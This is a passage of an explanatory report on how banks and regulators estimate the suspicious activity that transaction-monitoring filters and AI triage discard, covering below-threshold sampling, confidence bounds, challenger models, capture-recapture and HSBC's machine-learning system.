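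**Singapore.** Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS expects institutions to set clear accountability for AI risk, manage that risk throughout a system's life, and control risks from suppliers' AI, all in proportion to the risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives the guidelines' two start dates and confirms that they cover AI agents. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

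The guidelines are about AI, so they cover the agent that closes alerts but not a plain dollar rule, even though a bank could discard the same payments with either. If a rule never raises an alert on payments below $50,000, investigators don't see those payments, just as they don't see the alerts an agent closes.

### European Union law on filters that precede a human decision

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Under Article 14, people overseeing such a system while it is in use must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027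 for those uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 6 exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task for a human assessment. Translating a file before an official reads it is clearly preparatory. Filtering is preparatory only for the items the filter passes on, because a person assesses only those. If software ranks 1,000 job applications and recruiters read only the top 200, the software has in effect decided the other 800.

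The Act's exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, that is, uses their personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, finances or behavior. Software that ranks job applicants on their merits normally profiles them, so it stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final choice.

A bank's money-laundering filter doesn't need the exemption, because monitoring customers for money laundering is not on the list. The entry on credit scoring also excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, and the Act's preamble says that fraud-detection systems provided for by EU law should not count as high-risk. Article 14 therefore does not require human oversight of a bank's ordinary alert filter.

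The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, also from 2024, applies to banks directly from July 10, 2027. Article 76 lets them use automated processes, including AI, to make decisions. The data these processes use must come from customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes on who its customers are and what they do. There must be "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to raise or lower the level of due diligence. Customers can ask for an explanation and contest the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious activity report.

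Closing an alert is not among these decisions, so software seems to be allowed to do it alone. This could change if the closure affects how closely the bank watches the customer, because monitoring is part of due diligence. If software closed five alerts on the furniture shop and then moved the shop into a group that gets lighter checks, a person would have to take part in moving the shop, but apparently not in closing the alerts.

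The rights to an explanation and a challenge protect customers whom the software wrongly treats as risky. They do little to help find the cases it missed, since a launderer whose alert the software closed has no reason to complain.

### Which rules reach the discarded alerts?

None of these texts expressly requires a bank to have people review a sample of the alerts its filter discards. Part 504 comes closest, because it is binding and requires continuing analysis of the thresholds. But a bank that passes 200 of its 1,000 alerts to investigators could try to comply by studying only those 200. If the lowest-scored alerts among them almost never led to a report, the bank might argue that its threshold was already low enough. That argument assumes the score ranks alerts correctly, and a model built without data on instant payments may give suspicious instant payments the lowest scores. NYDFS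 could reasonably reject the bank's analysis, but the rule's wording does not make clear whether that analysis is enough.

In the UK, a validator's strongest argument for examining the discarded alerts is the board's own risk appetite. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects it to include thresholds for acceptable model performance and a tolerance for errors. If the board decides that the filter may miss no more than one reportable alert in ten, somebody has to estimate how many it misses, and they can't do that from the 200 alerts that investigators read. But a board could instead define acceptable performance by the share of false alarms, which would leave the discarded alerts unexamined.

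OSFI and MAS leave at least as much to judgment, because the effort they expect depends on the institution's own risk rating of the model. For an alert filter, that rating depends partly on how much suspicious activity the filter misses, so a bank that has never checked could rate the filter as low-risk and then use the rating to justify not checking. The EU's automated-decision clause does not require even a risk rating for closing an alert, so a European bank would have to base the case for sampling on its general duty to detect and report suspicious activity.

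## Testing what falls below the threshold

The OCC told examiners in a 2021 handbook that there is "no definitive way to measure" how much suspicious activity took place in a given period, so nobody can calculate what share of it the software caught. Instead, according to the handbook, banks commonly assess the alerts their system raised and separately have people review a sample of the activity that raised none. The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026, but banks can still run this test, which remains the most direct way to estimate how much a filter misses.

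### Above and below the line

Bankers call the threshold "the line." Suppose a filter handles 100,000 items in a year and passes the 2,000 with the highest scores to investigators. Of these, 400 lead to a suspicious activity report, a yield of 20%. In above-threshold testing, the bank uses these 2,000 results to work out what it would lose by raising the threshold. If the 500 lowest-scored of the 2,000 led to only ten reports, a higher threshold would save a quarter of the reviews but lose those ten reports. The test takes little work because the bank already has the data.

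Below-threshold testing covers the other 98,000 items. The bank has no results for these, so it has to pay for new reviews. In *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models*, a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, Vis (2022) explains that a bank tests above the threshold to reduce useless alerts, and below it to check that the misses stay within the risk it is willing to accept.

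Results from alerts above the threshold can provide some evidence of missed cases below it. If alerts just above the threshold often lead to reports, items just below it probably would too. But these results give no information about suspicious items that the software scored very low.

### Running the test

The bank first defines the discarded population. For a triage layer, this is everything the software held back in a chosen period, including alerts that a cap suppressed or that software closed. A detection rule leaves no such list because it never created alerts for the transactions below its threshold, so the bank has to rerun the rule on past transactions with a lower one. Oracle's *Scenario Execution*, the documentation for a widely sold monitoring system, tells users to choose "some suitably low value" and analyze the extra alerts. The value chosen limits what the test can find. Luttrell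 (2023), in *Optimizing your AML program with above-the-line/below-the-line testing*, gives the example of a rule that reacts to wire transfers of $50,000, which a bank might rerun at $40,000. The rerun would find wires between the two amounts but would still miss a customer who sent a hundred wires of $9,000.

Next, someone outside the team that runs the filter draws a random sample from this population. A convenient batch, such as last week's discards, may differ from the rest.

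The reviewers should not see the scores. An analyst who knows that an item scored 6 out of 100, or that the batch came from below the threshold, will expect to find nothing and may look less carefully. To prevent this, the bank can remove the scores and mix the sample with items from above the threshold.

Reviewers then apply the normal investigation standard, with the same checks on the customer's history and the same people deciding whether to file. Vis distinguishes transactions that look interesting at first sight from those an investigator finds unusual and those the bank reports. If a bank counted interesting transactions below the threshold but reported ones above it, the two counts would not be comparable. Any find also starts the 30-day filing period.

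The bank uses the misses found in the sample to estimate the total number of misses and decide whether to move the threshold. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* calls for an objective process, so that a wish to keep costs low does not influence how reviewers judge the extra alerts. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), regulators have taken enforcement action where staff availability determined the test results. Good tests also do not guarantee a good decision. U.S. Bank and Merrill Lynch both found reportable activity in their own samples and left their limits in place.

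If the misses exceed its tolerance, the bank has to find a better threshold, and each candidate needs its own sample. Vis simulated several ways of searching among 20 possible thresholds, with 264 reviews for each one tested. Halving the remaining range each time generally took the fewest reviews. This method tests at most five thresholds, which requires 1,320 reviews. Vis assumes a review takes at least ten minutes, so 1,320 reviews would take at least 220 hours.

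Finally, the bank records what it did and why. In *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) asks for documentation of the detection rules and the assumptions, parameters and thresholds behind them. Luttrell advises keeping all working papers and test data for examiners. A good record would let someone who was not involved redraw the sample and reach the same estimate. It should also cover decisions to leave a threshold unchanged, which are the ones an examiner is most likely to question.

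### Three finds in 300 reviews

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 300 of the 98,000 discarded items and find 3 that deserved a report. The miss rate in the sample is 1%, which the bank scales up to the whole population:

Estimated misses = 98,000 × 3/300 = 980

Estimated recall = 400 / (400 + 980) = 29%

The filter therefore passed on fewer than a third of the items that deserved a report, although investigators saw a respectable yield of 20%.

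Three finds give only a rough estimate, since another random sample could easily have contained one or six. Vis recommends calculating the uncertainty with the Clopper-Pearson method. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which a sample of 300 would contain three or fewer productive items only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which the sample would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time. Here the limits are about 0.2% and 2.9%, or roughly 200 and 2,800 misses, so the 95% interval for recall runs from about 12% to 66%. The simpler textbook formula, which relies on a bell curve, works badly for rare events, and here its lower limit would be a negative number of misses.

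A miss rate of 1% is high in this example, because 1% of 98,000 is more than twice the number of productive items that investigators found. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, describes a bank whose machine-learning model dismisses low-risk alerts automatically while staff check a sample. The bank tracks the percentage of alerts that the system wrongly dismisses. Vis also expresses a bank's tolerance as a maximum miss rate among discarded items. The filter in this example would meet a limit of 5%, even though it probably misses about 70% of what it should catch. A bank that wants to limit the share of suspicious activity it misses should set a target for recall instead.

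Estimating recall also requires scaling each sample's productive share up to the number of items on that side of the line. Vis instead divides the productive share above the line by the sum of the shares above and below, which works only if equal numbers of items lie on each side. Here that would give 20 / (20 + 1), or 95%, when the correct estimate is 29%.

### When reviewers find nothing

If the 300 reviews had found no productive items, the estimate would be zero misses and 100% recall. But if 1% of the discarded items were productive, a random sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of 300 therefore can't rule out that about 1% of the discarded items are productive.

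If a sample of *n* items is clean, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, because the calculation uses a one-in-20 chance of error. A two-sided interval, like the one for the three finds, would raise the limit to about 3.7/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

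The table applies the rule to the example, in which investigators found 400 productive items above the line.

| Reviews with no finds | Highest miss rate allowed | Misses among 98,000 | Recall the bank can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9,800 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% | 980 | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 98 | 80% |
| 6,600 | 0.045% | 44 | 90% |

The last row is worked backwards from a recall of at least 90%. At that recall, the filter can have missed no more than 44 items, because 400 is 90% of 444. Those 44 items are 0.045% of the discarded population, and 3 divided by 0.045% is about 6,600. Reviewing 6,600 items at ten minutes each would take 1,100 hours, and investigators normally do less than a third that many reviews in a year.

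Finding a single productive item among the 6,600 would lower the supported recall to about 85%. Even a very good filter would usually fail, because with a true recall of 95% it would have about 21 misses, and the sample would contain at least one of them about three times in four. Few banks will pay for a test of this size. A bank that reviews 300 items and finds nothing can say only that recall is probably above 29%, which is much less reassuring than "no misses found."

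A bank that reports only its best estimate has a reason to keep its samples small. If 1% of the discards are productive, a sample of 30 will include no productive cases about 74% of the time, and the bank can then report perfect recall.

Medical researchers face the same problem. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of liver cancer, began with 981 candidate markers that seemed absent from healthy tissue. After a calculation based on the rule of three, only 8 had adequate support under one criterion. According to the study, finding no instances of a rare marker is the expected result whether or not healthy tissue contains it.

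### Where to take the sample

These figures assume a random sample of everything the filter discarded. Luttrell and Deloitte describe a narrower test, in which the bank lowers the threshold somewhat and reviews the alerts just under the old one. This test suits a bank deciding whether to lower its threshold a little. If the score ranks items well, misses will be most common just below the old threshold, and reviewers will find more of them per hour than in a random sample.

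Launderers who knew a bank's secret threshold would keep their payments just under it. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) tested for this at one bank and found that the distribution of transactions did not change when the bank moved its threshold. This suggests that launderers there did not know the threshold.

Sampling just below the threshold cannot show how many misses lie further down. In Vis's example, a bank tests a threshold of €25,000 by sampling transactions between €20,000 and €25,000. If that range contains few suspicious transactions, the bank will approve the threshold even if there are many below €20,000. In simulated data on split cash deposits, two of the search methods missed the correct threshold by about 14 levels out of 20 when they sampled only just below the threshold, but their median error was zero when they sampled from the whole range below it. The difference was much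 smaller in the other two simulations, but a real bank doesn't know in advance which simulation its own data resemble.

A bank can estimate its total misses from a random sample of all discarded items, even if the score ranks those items badly. But most of the reviews go to harmless items, and the bank learns little about where to set the threshold from three finds scattered among 98,000 items.

The bank can get some of both advantages through stratified sampling, which means dividing the discards into bands by score and taking a random sample from each. For example, it might review 200 items in each of three bands.

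| Score band | Discarded items | Reviewed | Productive | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the line | 3,000 | 200 | 20 | 300 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 200 | 4 | 300 |
| Bottom | 80,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 98,000 | 600 | 24 | 600 |

The bank has to scale up the results for each band separately. Pooling them would give a miss rate of 4% (24 finds in 600 reviews) and an estimate of 3,920 misses. That estimate would give too much weight to one band, which received a third of the reviews but contains only 3% of the items.

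With 600 estimated misses, recall is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Lowering the threshold to include the top band would add 3,000 reviews and about 300 reports, raising recall to 70%. About 10% of the extra reviews would lead to reports, half the current rate. Including the middle band would also add about 300 reports, but would require 15,000 more reviews. With these figures, a bank has a good case for lowering the threshold by one band and can explain why it stopped there. A simple random sample of 600 would have included only about 18 items from the top band, too few to support that decision.

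The bottom band may still contain many misses. If reviewers find none in 200 reviews, the rule of three implies that the miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 1,200 misses among 80,000 items. At that rate, recall after the change would be 32%, not 70%. A bank that mainly wants to know its total misses should therefore put most of its reviews into the bottom band, even though reviewers will find very little there.

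Bands can also be based on products or data feeds. If a model built without data on instant payments ranks them all low, they may be a tiny part of the bottom band, and a sample of 200 could easily contain none. Putting them in a separate band would ensure that reviewers see some of them. Running a second model on the same data can help reviewers decide where to look, but it can't replace a random sample for estimating the total.

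### Planted test cases

Testers can also create suspicious activity and check whether the filter catches it, much as they feed misspelled names to a sanctions filter. They might add a copy of the furniture shop's cash deposits to the data and see whether an alert reaches an investigator. If 45 of 50 planted cases reach an investigator, recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%.

This interval is much narrower than the one from 300 random reviews and took far less work to get, but it applies only to the kinds of cases the tester planted. Testers plant patterns they know about, and the people who wrote the detection rules probably had the same patterns in mind, so recall could be 90% for planted cases and 29% for real ones.

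Planted cases are more useful for checking the stages before an alert exists. If the tester enters the fictitious deposits in a copy of the bank's ledgers and they never reach the monitoring system, the bank has found a gap in coverage. The cases also pass through every later stage, so they test a rule, a score and an AI agent together. The bank should run them in a copy of the live system or label them clearly, so that nobody files a report on a fictitious customer.

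HKMA used a related method for its 2024 review. Its testing software rebuilt banks' detection rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those from the live systems. Most rules worked as intended. This kind of test can expose wrongly mapped data, faulty transaction codes and misconfigured thresholds, but it can't show that a correctly configured threshold is too high. In its *Guidance Paper on Transaction Monitoring, Transaction Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2018), since replaced by a newer version, HKMA told banks to run periodic sample tests for sanctions lists bought from outside suppliers.

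### How lawyers test a discard pile

Lawyers have developed almost the same test for documents. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that are relevant, or "responsive", to the other side's requests. When there are too many to read, software ranks them, and people may never open the low-ranked ones. An elusion test estimates how many responsive documents were missed as a result. Reviewers read a random sample of the unopened documents, and the share that is responsive is the elusion rate, equivalent to the 1% miss rate in the bank example. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a document review program, describes this test and a version that samples the whole project to estimate recall as well.

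The two sides in a lawsuit may disagree about whether to sample at all. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2021), the plaintiffs proposed a random sample of the "null set," meaning the documents that the search did not return or that reviewers marked as irrelevant. The defendants proposed discussing further steps only if the requesting side reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. The requesting side would find it hard to meet that condition without seeing the null set. A bank has the same difficulty if it samples cases below the threshold only when it suspects a problem.

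*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, argues against fixed sample sizes because the right size depends on how many responsive documents the review has found, how many documents it discarded, the minimum recall the parties want and the elusion rate they expect. The same applies to banks. A common choice, 95% confidence with a margin of error of five percentage points, requires at most about 400 reviews. But five percentage points of 98,000 items is 4,900, about twelve times the 400 productive items the bank knows about, so the bank could learn almost nothing about recall from a sample chosen this way.

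An elusion test assumes that the reviewers' earlier decisions were correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that the test can overestimate recall when used alone, and recommends also sampling the documents already reviewed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois took this approach in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order on how the parties should search their electronic documents. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, the validation set mixed 500 documents that a reviewer had coded responsive, 500 coded non-responsive and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. An expert then read them all without knowing which group each document came from.

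A bank could copy this design. Suppose an expert rereads samples from the 2,000 items that investigators reviewed, confirms 90% of the productive ones and decides that 5% of the others deserved a report. Applied to all 400 productive items and 1,600 others, those rates imply that the filter and the investigators together caught 360 deserving items and that investigators wrongly closed 80. The filter held back an estimated 980 more. Recall for the whole process is therefore 360 out of 1,420, or 25%, compared with the 29% estimated by sampling only the discard pile.

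### Reviewer error, uncertain labels and old samples

When misses are rare, even a low rate of reviewer error can produce more false alarms than real misses. If reviewers wrongly judge one innocent item in 100 to be suspicious, they will flag about three items in 300 even if the filter missed nothing. A second investigator should therefore check every item reviewers flag, which takes little time because there are so few.

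Reviewers can also make the opposite error and clear a suspicious item, which is harder to notice because the item then looks like everything else they cleared. To check for this, the bank can have someone reread some of the cleared items, or mix known suspicious cases into the sample and count how many the reviewers recognize. If they recognize only three in four, the three suspicious items they found suggest that the sample contained about four, and the estimate rises from 980 misses to about 1,300.

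Even perfectly careful reviewers can only judge suspicion, since a report is not proof of a crime. Deloitte compares suspicious transactions to mules, which share features with both horses and donkeys, except that no genetic test can settle the doubtful cases. Two investigators can judge each borderline item separately under a written standard, and the bank can record how often they disagree. If they disagree on half of the finds, the estimate of misses is much less certain than the statistical interval suggests. The bank should also describe the result as recall of reportable activity, not of money laundering. It can also grade the finds by seriousness, because missing a laundering network matters more than missing a marginal report the bank would have filed mainly to be safe.

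Samples also go out of date, so a test of last year's discards reveals little about a product the bank launched this year. The banks that HKMA examined reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after events such as a surge in alerts, a change in products or the discovery of a new laundering method. Luttrell suggests a review every 12 to 18 months and adds mergers, rapid growth and new branches to the list of triggers.

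A bank can shorten the delay by reviewing 25 randomly chosen discards a month instead of 300 once a year, at about the same cost. At a miss rate of 1%, reviewers would find one productive item every four months on average. If a new product raised the rate to 10%, they would find two or three a month, and the bank could investigate within weeks.

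## Challenger models and machine-learned alert scores

Most discarded items in a random sample are harmless, but a challenger model, run on the same data as the live model, can help reviewers find the items most likely to matter. Effective challenge is a separate practice in which people challenge a model, and they may use a challenger model as a tool.

### Running two models side by side

Only the live model's scores decide which items reach the investigators' queue. The challenger scores the same items, but its scores go into a log that investigators can't see. Afterwards, the bank compares the same number of top-scored items from each model, because a challenger that could flag twice as many items would find more cases even if it ranked them no better.

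The filter in the earlier example handled 100,000 items in a year and passed on 2,000, of which 400 led to a report. Suppose a challenger picks its own 2,000 items, and 900 of them are also on the live model's list.

| Chosen by | Items | Led to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 900 | 200 |
| Live model only | 1,100 | 200 |
| Challenger only | 1,100 | 100 |
| Neither model | 96,900 | Unknown |

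Investigators have already read everything the live model chose, so the extra work is the 1,100 items that only the challenger chose. Reviewers should not know which model picked an item. In this example they find 100 misses, or one in 11 items. At the 1% miss rate from the earlier example, they would need to review about 10,000 randomly sampled items to find as many.

The challenger found 300 cases and the live model found 400, but 100 of the challenger's cases were ones the live model missed. A bank that compared only the totals would drop the challenger without checking whether those 100 cases have something in common. If 60 of them involve instant payments, the live model probably ranks those payments badly, and the bank can retrain it or add a rule. The 200 cases that only the live model found matter if the bank is considering a switch, because switching would have gained 100 cases and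 lost 200.

The bank can't scale up the 100 misses as it would a random sample, because the challenger selected items it scored as suspicious. The comparison also gives no direct evidence about the 96,900 items that neither model chose.

A bank may also worry that a challenger will produce evidence against it. FinCEN and the federal banking agencies addressed this in a 2018 joint statement, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and Federal Banking Agencies Encourage Innovative Approaches to BSA/AML Compliance*. If a bank tests AI-based monitoring and finds suspicious activity that its existing processes missed, the agencies "will not automatically assume that banks' existing processes are deficient," though they may still reach that conclusion on other evidence.

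### Where supervisors use the term

In its 2021 handbook, the OCC also calls a benchmark model a "challenger model". A bank typically builds one while developing the model it plans to use. The bank analyzes the differences in their performance and may keep both running to find weaknesses in the live model. If the live model performs badly, the challenger can temporarily replace it.

That handbook is no longer in force. SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, mentions only "benchmarking to other models." The revised guideline from Canada's OSFI does not use the word "challenger" either, but OSFI wants institutions to keep a retired model for a set period as "a benchmark or fallback."

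The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines challenger models as alternative implementations of the same theory, or implementations of alternative theories and assumptions. It says that how much a bank has compared a model with challengers should affect the model's risk rating, and that a retired model may serve as a challenger.

A bank can run the same test under either name. The US agencies' older advice on interpreting the results was more useful than the label, but SR 26-2 omits it. Under the 2011 guidance, reproduced in the OCC's handbook, a discrepancy should lead to an investigation but does not prove the live model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. A close match counts in the model's favor, but the agencies warned that it could give a bank "a false degree of comfort."

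### Estimating what both models missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then catching a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch are marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. A bank can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two models.

The challenger found 200 of the live model's 400 cases, or half. If it finds half of all cases, its 300 finds imply a total of 600:

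Estimated total = 400 × 300 / 200 = 600

Together the models found 500 different cases out of an estimated 600, so they both missed about 100. The live model found 400, so its recall would be 400 out of 600, or 67%. The usual 95% interval for the total is narrow, roughly 570 to 630.

The calculation assumes the models' errors are independent, meaning the challenger is as likely to find a case the live model missed as one it caught. In practice, some cases are easier than others for almost any model to find. Suppose there are really 750 cases, of which 250 follow familiar patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, and 500 do not.

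| | All cases | Live model found | Challenger found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 250 | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| Unfamiliar patterns | 500 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 750 | 400 | 300 | 200 |

Within each row the errors are independent. For example, each model finds 80% of the familiar cases, and both find 64%, which is 80% of 80%. But the bank sees only the totals for the two models and their overlap, which are the same as before, so it again estimates a total of 600 cases. In fact there are 250 cases that neither model found, not 100, and the live model's recall is 53%, not 67%. The true total is also far outside the 95% interval, which allows for chance but not for a false assumption.

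The general rule follows from the formula. If the live model finds a share *p* of all cases, the challenger finds a share *q*, and both find a share *b*, then:

Estimated total / true total = *p* × *q* / *b*

If the models' errors are independent, *b* equals *p* × *q* and the estimate is right on average. If the models tend to find the same cases, *b* is larger and the estimate is too low. In this example, *p* × *q* is 0.213 and *b* is 0.267, so the estimate is 80% of the true total.

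Cases that neither model could find do not affect the estimate. If another 250 cases involved a payment type missing from both models' data, the true total would be 1,000 and the estimate would still be 600.

Two alert scores at the same bank are likely to share weaknesses. They often use the same data feeds, and if developers trained both on the bank's past investigations, both learned mostly from cases the old filter let through. SR 26-2 lists "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies" among the sources of aggregate model risk. A second implementation of the same theory is therefore a poor challenger for this estimate, although it meets the UK definition.

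A detector that needs no labels may be a better choice. *JevRisk* (2026), a paper on assessing financial risk with a language model, gives the example of the isolation forest, which scores how unusual an account's activity is. Such a detector doesn't inherit the old filter's mistakes, but it may miss a launderer who imitates an ordinary shop.

The estimate can also be too high. If one model specializes in cash and the other in wires, they will find few of the same cases. With an overlap of 50 cases instead of 200, the formula would give a total of 2,400. A bank can therefore treat 600 as a minimum only if it has good reason to think the two models share weaknesses.

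A random sample of the discards provides a check that does not depend on either model. In the earlier example, the sample of 300 implied about 1,380 productive items in all, with an interval from roughly 600 to 3,200. This estimate is much less precise than the capture-recapture one, but it suggests that the true total is probably above 600.

### What experiments have measured

Most experiments on machine-learned scores provide stronger evidence that the models reduce false alarms than that they miss few suspicious cases. In 2020, Jullum and colleagues described an influential early test of a model at DNB, a Norwegian bank. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Cutting reviews by about half therefore meant missing a fifth of those cases. The 80% can also cover only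 cases that someone had identified as suspicious, so it does not measure how much of all the suspicious activity at the bank the model detected.

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown cases by creating the data themselves. They then know who every launderer is and can count misses exactly, including accounts that no model flagged, though only for the laundering patterns they planted. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) used such synthetic data to test a method for detecting smurfing, in which launderers move money in small amounts through many accounts. When the researchers combined the method's scores with decision-tree models, around 70% of alerts were correct, except with one pattern that used existing money mules. For two older methods, more than half of the alerts were false.

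*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* notes that synthetic data are common because banks keep real transactions confidential. SynthAML, one of the datasets it describes, consists of synthetic alerts and transactions, so it is better suited to testing how well a model ranks alerts than how well it finds activity that never raised an alert.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* describes a hypothetical scenario in which a machine-learning model would reduce the number of alerts from 533,000 a day to about 255, which 12 to 14 analysts could handle. The model is meant to produce a small number of alerts that are very likely to be laundering, which the paper distinguishes from "finding most laundering."

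The Rwandan system also has two anomaly detectors, one of them an isolation forest, which look for unusual activity. When the main model sends an alert to an analyst, the alert shows whether the detectors also flagged the account. This may help the analyst judge the alert, but it can't reveal cases the main model missed. To find those, the team would have to review accounts that the detectors flagged but the main model scored low, which would make the detectors challenger models.

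A model's position in the process also affects what its test results mean. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes a machine-learning model as a secondary system that uses signals from a primary system, such as a set of rules, as its input. Transactions that raise no signal would never reach the model, so testing it on every transaction would overstate what the two systems catch together.

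Tests of language-model agents have so far dealt more with investigation than with filtering. *AMLBench* (2026) is based on real incidents of money laundering on blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments. For each case, the agent receives a blockchain, a time window and some initial clues. It searches for transfers, uses what it finds to choose the next search, and finally submits a structured result. The researchers change only the language model and keep the tools and guidance the same. Because every case starts from a known incident, even a perfect score would not show that an agent could spot laundering that nobody had pointed out.

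*JevRisk* is closer to triage because it uses a language model's probability as a risk score to rank customers. The data include each customer's occupation and an existing risk rating. The test treats these ratings as correct, so it can show whether the model agrees with them, but not whether the model would identify a launderer who had been rated safe.

### HSBC's switch to Google's model

HSBC has gone further than most banks in replacing its rules with machine learning. Nish Ranatunga, its head of financial crime risk models, describes the change in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025). The bank first used machine learning to score the output of its old rules and decide which results to send to a person, then made it the main detection system. The change matters for recall because a score applied to the rules' alerts can only remove some of them,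 while a model that examines all transactions can find activity the rules missed.

HSBC developed the system, called Dynamic Risk Assessment, with Google Cloud. It went live for retail customers in the UK in the second half of 2021, according to *HSBC* (Katkov, 2023), a profile for the consultancy Celent. In the UK, the bank runs it each month on two years of activity, which includes 8 billion transactions across 63 million accounts. Olivier Franses, who runs HSBC's financial crime detection in Asia, told Samtani (2025), in *Shedding Light on HSBC's Use of Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, that the system covered more than 85% of the bank's customers in the region by April 2025.

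The companies' own figures describe the 60% reduction differently. In *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, on Google Cloud's website, HSBC's May (2023) reported that the system found two to four times as much suspicious activity as the old one, with 60% fewer alerts. *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, on HSBC's website, instead gives 60% fewer "false positive cases."

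Those two claims are different. Suppose the old rules raised 1,000 alerts, of which 50 were genuine, and the new system finds 100 genuine cases. If it raises 60% fewer alerts, the total falls to 400, of which 300 are false positives, a 68% drop in false positives. If it raises 60% fewer false positives, the total falls to 480 alerts, a drop of 52%. Google repeats the claim about false positives on its Google Cloud product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, with the footnote "As measured by HSBC," so this is not separate confirmation.

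According to May's footnote, HSBC compared the 12 months after launch with the 12 months before it, allowing for seasonal effects and leaving out the first month after launch because of backlogs. If the underlying activity was similar in both periods, the old rules were catching at most half of what there was to find, and at most a quarter where the new system found four times as much. This is striking evidence of how much the old rules missed, but it does not show how much the new model misses.

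Even the evidence about the rules has weaknesses. The comparison does not correct for a possible increase in laundering between the two years. Franses also said that some suspicious activity may previously have been found only through manual processes or other controls. The new system may therefore be finding some cases that staff would once have found themselves.

Running both systems over the same months would avoid the first problem. HSBC tests the model before each national launch, and Katkov reports that it must outperform the existing system in that country. That is a challenger test, but a model can find more cases in total and still miss some that the old system caught. If the old rules found 100 cases and the new model finds 250, including only 60 of the old ones, the bank misses 40 cases that it used to catch.

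Google's tools give banks a recall figure, but only for known cases. The model learns from a bank's past suspicious activity reports and records of customers it has dropped, according to Google Cloud's *AML AI overview*. To test the model, the bank chooses a number of investigations a month, or a number of customers who should score above the threshold. The software then calculates the share of known risky customers the model would have caught at that workload and at higher and lower ones. In an example from Google Cloud's *Evaluate a model*, the model catches 48 of 60 known customers at 5,000 investigations a month, and 51 at 8,000. A bank can use these figures to see what it would gain from extra staff, but they exclude risky customers whom nobody identified.

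HSBC faced the same gap when regulators asked about types of laundering it had not yet seen among its customers. With rules, a bank can point to the rule that covers each type. Franses said that HSBC had to show that performance on known risks was so high that it would also be high on unseen ones. That argument is weak if unfamiliar laundering is harder to detect, as in the example with 750 cases. Planting examples of the unfamiliar types in the data would test more directly whether the bank can detect them.

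There is little independent evidence. Celent gave HSBC an award and states that neither company sponsored its profile, but the results Katkov reports are largely the bank's own. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes an unnamed global bank that is almost certainly HSBC, because its system has the same name and was a joint project with a cloud provider. HKMA gives the same figures and adds that investigations were about 50% faster, but does not explain how they were measured.

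HKMA adds that the bank had to show several regulators that detection would be at least as good as before. That requirement has some value because it gave people outside the bank a reason to examine the evidence, but HKMA does not publish what they saw. The bank also reported filing more than 137,000 suspicious activity reports worldwide in 2025, but that figure can't be used to estimate recall without the number of misses.

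Replacing the rules has also created a risk that missing data will go unnoticed. Franses explained that if transactions go missing from a rules-based system, the number of alerts soon drops and staff notice. A machine-learning model may go on raising alerts from a customer's longer history, so the gap is less obvious. HSBC has added data checks for this reason.

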